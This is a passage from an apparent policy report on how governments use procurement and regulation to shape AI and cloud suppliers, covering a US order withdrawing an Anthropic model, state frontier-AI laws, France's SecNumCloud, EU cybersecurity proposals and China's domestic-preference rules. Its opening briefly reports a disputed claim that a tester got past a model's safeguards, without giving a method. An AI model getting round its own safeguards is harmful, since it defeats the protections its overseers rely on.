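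The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

Anthropic obeyed this letter the same evening, although it had refused the Pentagon's contract terms with billions of dollars at stake. Violating export controls can be a crime, unlike declining a contract. The letter also affected every customer at once, whereas the Pentagon's offices had 180 days to remove Claude under its exclusion.

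But the letter gave other developers no standard to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Competitors could learn from this that cooperating with officials was wise, but not how strong their safeguards had to be.

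The order may have encouraged OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. But OpenAI had already promised to cooperate, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of the promise.

A general licensing system would need more than such letters. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not have created one by executive order without existing statutory authority or a new law. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a law that would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

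### State laws

Three states have passed laws that apply to large frontier developers whether or not they sell to any government. The table includes details from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| State | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
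| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any state. These laws already reach further than a federal purchasing condition could, because a developer cannot avoid them by giving up government customers.

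They are weaker on what a developer must achieve. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that none of them requires safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A developer could comply by publishing a modest framework and following it. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

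Before Congress passes a law, a purchasing rule could add the missing standard for developers that want federal contracts. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to have seen such a rule as a first step. Its May letter also asked for an enforcement office that could impose civil penalties, and in August its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed a federal regulator that would set binding minimum standards. Under that proposal, the government could intervene in an emergency that the standards did not cover, but a court would promptly review its decision. The process included no comparable protection for Anthropic when it received the Commerce Department's letter.

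## European and Chinese rules that favour domestic suppliers

GSA proposed in March 2026 to buy only "American AI Systems" and dropped the idea three months later. France and China have had purchasing rules with a similar effect for years. Both governments say these rules protect security, but the rules also move sales from foreign companies to domestic ones. That makes them a good place to look for protectionist capture.

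### France's SecNumCloud certificate

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, created the SecNumCloud certificate for cloud services in 2016. Much of it resembles FedRAMP. BSA, a trade association for large software companies, welcomed SecNumCloud's reliance on widely used international security standards. But it objected to the requirements on where data is stored and on immunity from foreign law that ANSSI was about to add in version 3.2, which took effect in March 2022.

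Article 19.6 of the standard is meant to secure that immunity by limiting ownership from outside the EU. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a single non-EU shareholder may hold no more than about a quarter of the company, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. They also may not have a veto or nominate most of the board. A French cloud company would therefore no longer qualify if an American fund bought 45% of it, even if its servers, staff and encryption stayed the same. Providers must also keep customer and technical data in the EU and support the service with staff based there, according to ITIF (2025). ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours open digital trade, calls the scheme one of Europe's most protectionist digital rules.

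French agencies must use a certified service only for particularly sensitive data, such as legally protected secrets and information necessary for essential state functions, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). This requirement began as government policy and became law in 2024. A decree of April 2026 made it enforceable for certain data, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by the certification body LSTI. The rule already affects private customers too. LSTI adds that the electronic invoicing platforms French businesses use must also choose a certified host if they rely on a cloud provider.

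The first cloud to qualify under version 3.2 was OUTSCALE, owned by the French software company Dassault Systèmes, according to the company's *OUTSCALE, the first Cloud qualified with SecNumCloud 3.2*. American technology can also qualify if a European company controls it. In December 2025 ANSSI certified S3NS, which runs licensed Google technology under the control of Thales, a French defence group.

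Such a licence solves only part of the problem. Thales can refuse an American demand for data, but S3NS still depends on Google for its core software. Abilian, a site that scores cloud services for independence from foreign control, gives S3NS full marks for operating under EU law but only 125 of 167 points for protection from foreign laws.

### What US law can compel

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Paris. US foreign intelligence law has also let agencies compel providers to help collect foreigners' communications without a separate warrant for each person. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French data to the American government without French consent.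 He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

The usual remedy is to encrypt the data and have the agency keep the keys, so that its cloud provider has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored files but less well for AI. A model normally has to process a readable prompt to answer it, so a ministry that uses a chatbot to summarise police reports has to trust whoever runs the chatbot with their contents.

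Governments also worry about losing the service altogether. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, and a European hospital that relied on one of them would have lost it for almost three weeks.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, argued on security grounds in *Cloud* for immunity criteria in the planned European cloud certificate. It wanted them to be optional, so that buyers with sensitive data could ask for them and others could ignore them.

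Opponents reply that ownership rules can make customers less secure. *Building Resilience?*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, argues that such rules would deprive Europeans of leading security technology, make it harder to manage risks across borders and lead other countries to retaliate. The point about technology has some merit, since the biggest cloud companies see more attacks and can spend more on defence. But hackers still stole government email from Microsoft in 2023, and better defences against hackers do not protect customers from a lawful order to the provider.

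The French rule is easier to criticise for treating all foreign owners alike. A Canadian or Japanese owner counts against a provider as much as a Chinese one, although the three countries' governments differ greatly in their powers and intentions.

### The dispute over a European certificate

In 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design a single certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS. France wanted its immunity requirement included at the highest level. EUISS, the EU's security research institute, reports that Italy, Spain, Germany and many European cloud companies agreed.

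Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed a joint paper against the requirement in July 2022. According to EUISS's *Technical is political* (2025), they argued that it would exclude too many companies, notably American ones, and bring political criteria into a technical scheme. US industry associations also opposed it. When ENISA's draft of May 2023 included the requirement anyway, the opposition grew to twelve countries, led by the Netherlands.

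ENISA's next draft, dated 22 March 2024, removed the requirement. Foreign providers would no longer have had to form a joint venture or work with a European company to reach the top level, as Agence Europe's *France appeals to Legal Service of Council of EU* reports. France asked the Council's lawyers to check whether the change was legal. In April, Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom publicly asked governments to restore the requirement, according to Nordot.

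France also had its own scheme, SecNumCloud, to defend. A European certificate would normally replace national ones (Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain*), so a weaker EUCS could have abolished SecNumCloud. *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) described the talks as deadlocked, and the EUCS was still unfinished in June 2026.

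The certificate would be voluntary, but ITIF's *The EU's Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025) explains that other EU laws let governments require public bodies and important companies to use certified providers. This helps explain the length of the fight, as does the amount of business at stake. The main American providers had 65% of the European cloud market in 2024, according to EUISS.

### The revised Cybersecurity Act

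On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a new version of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would restrict "high-risk suppliers" in sectors such as energy, transport, health and telecommunications. It has not become law. The proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, works in stages:

1. The Commission designates a country that poses "serious and structural non-technical risks". It considers, for example, whether local law makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, as Chinese law does, and whether hackers operate from the country unchecked.
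2. After a risk assessment, the Commission identifies the "key ICT assets" in a sector, meaning the equipment and software whose failure would do most damage. For telephone networks, the proposal lists them itself.
3. It lists the suppliers that are based in a designated country or controlled from one.
4. Operators must stop using those suppliers' products in the key assets. Mobile networks would have at most 36 months after the list appears.

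Listed suppliers could not compete for public contracts involving the key assets, receive related EU funding, help write European cybersecurity standards or hold a European cybersecurity certificate. An operator that kept banned equipment could be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The listing depends on who owns the supplier, so better engineering would not prevent it. But the supplier would see the preliminary findings on its ownership and could respond to them. It could also ask for an exemption if it had "clear evidence" of measures that ruled out interference by its government. The Commission would have nine months to decide and could require regular outside audits. The US government rejected similar safeguards that Kaspersky offered.

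Member states had more doubts about the proposal's method than its goal. The Council of the EU's May progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records that several of them had reservations about how the Commission would identify high-risk suppliers and had asked for advice on whether the EU had the power to act at all. An adviser to the EU's highest court strengthened those doubts when she wrote, in a case about the Estonian telephone company Elisa Eesti, that protecting national security remained a matter for each state (Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026)). By July many governments wanted more national control over decisions about high-risk suppliers, according to Tar's *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (2026). Telecompaper's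 *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that they later proposed a more flexible deadline than 36 months.

Then, in late November, the governments reportedly gave up the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, notes that Huawei could still face restrictions. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, says regulators would act against individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Governments still have to agree on the text with the European Parliament, where the Dutch member Bart Groothuis has criticised the decision.

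The change may help suppliers less than it seems. In the January text, only companies from designated countries could seek the exemption. A company banned individually under a separate emergency power got a hearing but no exemption. Unless the negotiators rewrite these articles, a supplier banned by name could have fewer ways to become eligible again than one banned because of its country.

The largest estimates of the cost come from people who oppose the law. Seventeen telecom executives warned in September that replacing equipment could cost up to €40 billion, according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry cited losses of more than €360 billion over five years. Britain expected its Huawei restrictions to cost up to £2 billion, and scaling that roughly to the EU, which has six to seven times as many people, suggests about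 £13 billion. The true figure could be higher, because the EU law would also cover fixed and satellite networks, but €360 billion looks implausible for equipment alone.

The chief executives of Orange and Deutsche Telekom signed that letter. Two years earlier, their companies had asked for rules to keep the most sensitive European clouds free of American control. Both companies sell cloud services and buy network equipment, so each position suited their business. That is a reason to discount a company's opinion of which foreign suppliers are dangerous, though it doesn't make either argument wrong.

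### Plans for buying cloud services and AI

The European Commission returned to cloud policy on 3 June 2026, when it proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. The proposal also has an industrial aim. By the Commission's figures, European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes four levels of assurance for cloud services sold to public bodies.

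| Level | Main requirements | Can an American-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited flaws to a foreign government | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU; a European certificate; source-code audits of foreign software; protection from foreign access, sanctions and export controls | In theory |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Only if the Commission recognises the US as meeting certain conditions |
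| 4 | EU ownership and control; no foreign control over the design of the software | No |

Almost every provider would need to meet Level 1, and governments would assess which of their own activities needed a higher level. Level 2 may be harder for American companies to meet than it looks, because they cannot easily exempt themselves from US export controls. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) predicts "immediate and material implications" for American cloud and software companies.

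Public buyers of cloud and AI services would also have to give credit for "Union added value", such as research done in the EU or hardware designed there. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, and the proposal says the criterion must not be decisive, but it would be in a close contest. A French AI developer that scored 90 on everything else and earned all 15 points would beat an American rival that scored 100 and earned 3.

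A frontier developer would most likely reach the upper levels the way Google did in France, by licensing its model to a European company that runs it. The developer would then have to place a copy of its model weights on machines it does not control. RAND recommended keeping weights on as few systems as possible, so a rule that protects Europe's data could make the model easier to steal. The levels are based on location, ownership and continuity of service, so testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not help a developer qualify. The EU's AI Act does require such testing, as well as protection of the most capable models, whether or not a developer sells to governments.

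### China's approved lists and price preference

China has two main instruments, and they work differently.

A Chinese state testing centre published its first list of "secure and reliable" processors, operating systems and databases in December 2023. Under guidelines issued at the same time, government bodies above township level were to require listed processors and operating systems when buying computers. All 18 processors on the first list came from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium. The list did not include Intel or AMD processors or Microsoft's Windows.

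Applicants had to hand over development documents and source code. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that an important criterion in the guidelines was how much of the design, development and production took place in China. Some approved chips are nevertheless based on foreign designs. Hygon's processors, for example, derive from one that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. As with S3NS in France, foreign technology could qualify if a domestic company controlled it.

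The second instrument is a price preference, in force since 1 January 2026. When domestic and foreign products compete for a government contract, officials deduct 20% from the domestic product's price before comparing bids. A Chinese server priced at 100,000 yuan counts as 80,000, so it beats a foreign server of equal quality priced at 85,000, and the agency pays 15,000 yuan more than the foreign server would have cost. A domestic product can cost up to 25% more than a foreign one and still match its price in the comparison.

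China's price preference depends on where a product is made rather than on who owns the manufacturer, so a foreign company with a factory in China can benefit. This gives foreign companies a reason to move production there, though the finance ministry is also due to set minimum shares of Chinese-made components for different products.

The effect on foreign sales is hard to isolate. Intel's revenue from China rose from $14.9 billion in 2023 to $15.5 billion in 2024, the first full year of the lists, and AMD's rose from $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion. These totals include sales to private buyers and chips for computers that China exports, so government sales could have fallen sharply even as the totals rose. Still, the figures show that the lists did not close the whole market at once. The Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities estimated that replacing foreign technology in government and eight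 major industries would cost about 660 billion yuan, or $91 billion, between 2023 and 2027, though some of that would have been spent on routine replacement anyway.

Officials have been stricter about AI chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic ones, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. A month earlier Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip maker Nvidia, had said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Purchasing rules were only part of the cause. The US had restricted exports of the best chips since 2022, and Beijing discouraged private companies from buying the weaker versions that Nvidia could still sell.

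These rules do not pressure American AI developers to change their safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have no government sales there to lose.

### The security exception in trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement is meant to limit this kind of preference. Its members, which include the US and the EU, must treat each other's suppliers no worse than their own, but only for the agencies, services and contract sizes that each has listed. China applied to join in 2007 but is still not a member, so the agreement does not constrain its lists or its 20% preference.

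France is bound by the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement through the EU. ITIF (2022) argues that France's SecNumCloud scheme breaks the agreement by in effect barring foreign cloud companies from government work, and that it also bars them from serving more than 600 firms that run vital or essential services. The obvious defence is Article III, which lets a member take any action "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action relates to buying arms or to purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes".

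The words "it considers" leave most, but not all, of the judgment to the government that wants the exception. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on similar wording in the agreement on trade in goods, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that a government must invoke security in good faith and that judges can check whether the circumstances the treaty names exist. By that reasoning, France could easily defend the rule for military files, but less easily for invoices.

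A supplier cannot bring a WTO case, and its government may not want to. The United States also restricts foreign suppliers on security grounds, and a ruling that narrowed the security exception would apply to American rules too. Enforcement is also weak because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore block the result by appealing, although the EU, China and some others have agreed on a substitute appeal process among themselves.

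China has complained to the WTO's services council about the EU's Cybersecurity Act revision, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). The services council was the natural place to complain because the revision also binds private operators and China has no rights under the procurement agreement. China's commerce ministry calls "non-technical risk" "highly subjective and arbitrary" (MOFCOM). This is a fair criticism, but China's own lists reward domestic production, which is not a technical measure of security either. The threat of retaliation seems to have influenced European governments more than any legal argument.

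### Capture by nationality and by compliance cost

Purchasing rules can protect domestic companies by excluding foreign ones. They can also protect established companies, without mentioning nationality, by being expensive to satisfy. For example, the cost of FedRAMP authorization alone favours large companies.

The two kinds of capture can have opposite effects. SecNumCloud's ownership limits hurt Amazon and help its smaller French competitors, whereas strict paperwork favours Amazon over them. The EU's proposed Level 2 combines both kinds, since a small Estonian hosting company would also have to pay for source-code audits of the foreign software it uses.

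Governments can lower compliance costs with grants, shared assessments or longer deadlines and still get the security they want. Those measures don't help a company excluded because of its ownership, which needs an exemption procedure or an agreement between governments about access to data.

The ownership rules are less useful for AI safety than costly security standards, which may at least lead a rich developer to protect its systems better. An ownership limit gives an American developer no reason to improve, just as the US ban gave Kaspersky none. It also gives a European competitor no reason to improve, because that company already meets the limit.

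### Telling a security rule from a protective one

Motives are hard to prove, and governments often have more than one. The design of a rule is easier to examine.

| Test | SecNumCloud | China's "secure and reliable" lists |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule judge conduct? | Partly. It sets security controls, but also limits foreign ownership | Partly. Evaluators examine documents and code, but favour Chinese development and production |
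| Can a foreign supplier pass? | Only by giving control to a European company | None did on the first list, though a licensed foreign design did |
| Can a small supplier pass? | Yes in principle, if it can afford the assessment | Unclear; it must support a full technical evaluation |
| Does the government publish its reasons? | It publishes the full standard, including the ownership limits | It publishes the approved products, but not why others failed |
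| Is there an appeal? | Yes, in the French administrative courts | No foreign supplier is known to have won one |

SecNumCloud does better on openness than on access. An American company can read exactly why it is ineligible, but a court could not overturn its exclusion unless the ownership limit itself were unlawful. The Chinese lists do worse on almost every test, and a rejected supplier may not learn what it would have to change to qualify.

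A rule can fail the first test without being protectionist. The federal ban on Kaspersky would fail it, yet was reasonable. China can point to American export controls as a reason not to depend on American chips. So it also matters how closely a rule's restrictions match the danger. France limits its rule mainly to sensitive data, which supports the security explanation. But the rule also treats Canadian and Chinese owners alike and covers invoicing platforms, which fits protectionism better. There is still a possible security reason to cover invoicing platforms, because a foreign intelligence service would be interested in a complete record of who buys what from whom in France.

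Price and scoring preferences are easier to classify as industrial policy. China's 20% rule lets a foreign server win if it is cheap enough, but a low price would not make the server safe if it could leak state secrets. The EU's 15 points for "Union added value" work the same way. A government that thought a supplier dangerous would exclude it or make it fix the danger. Governments may have good reasons to favour domestic production, but they should count the extra cost as support for industry rather than spending on security.
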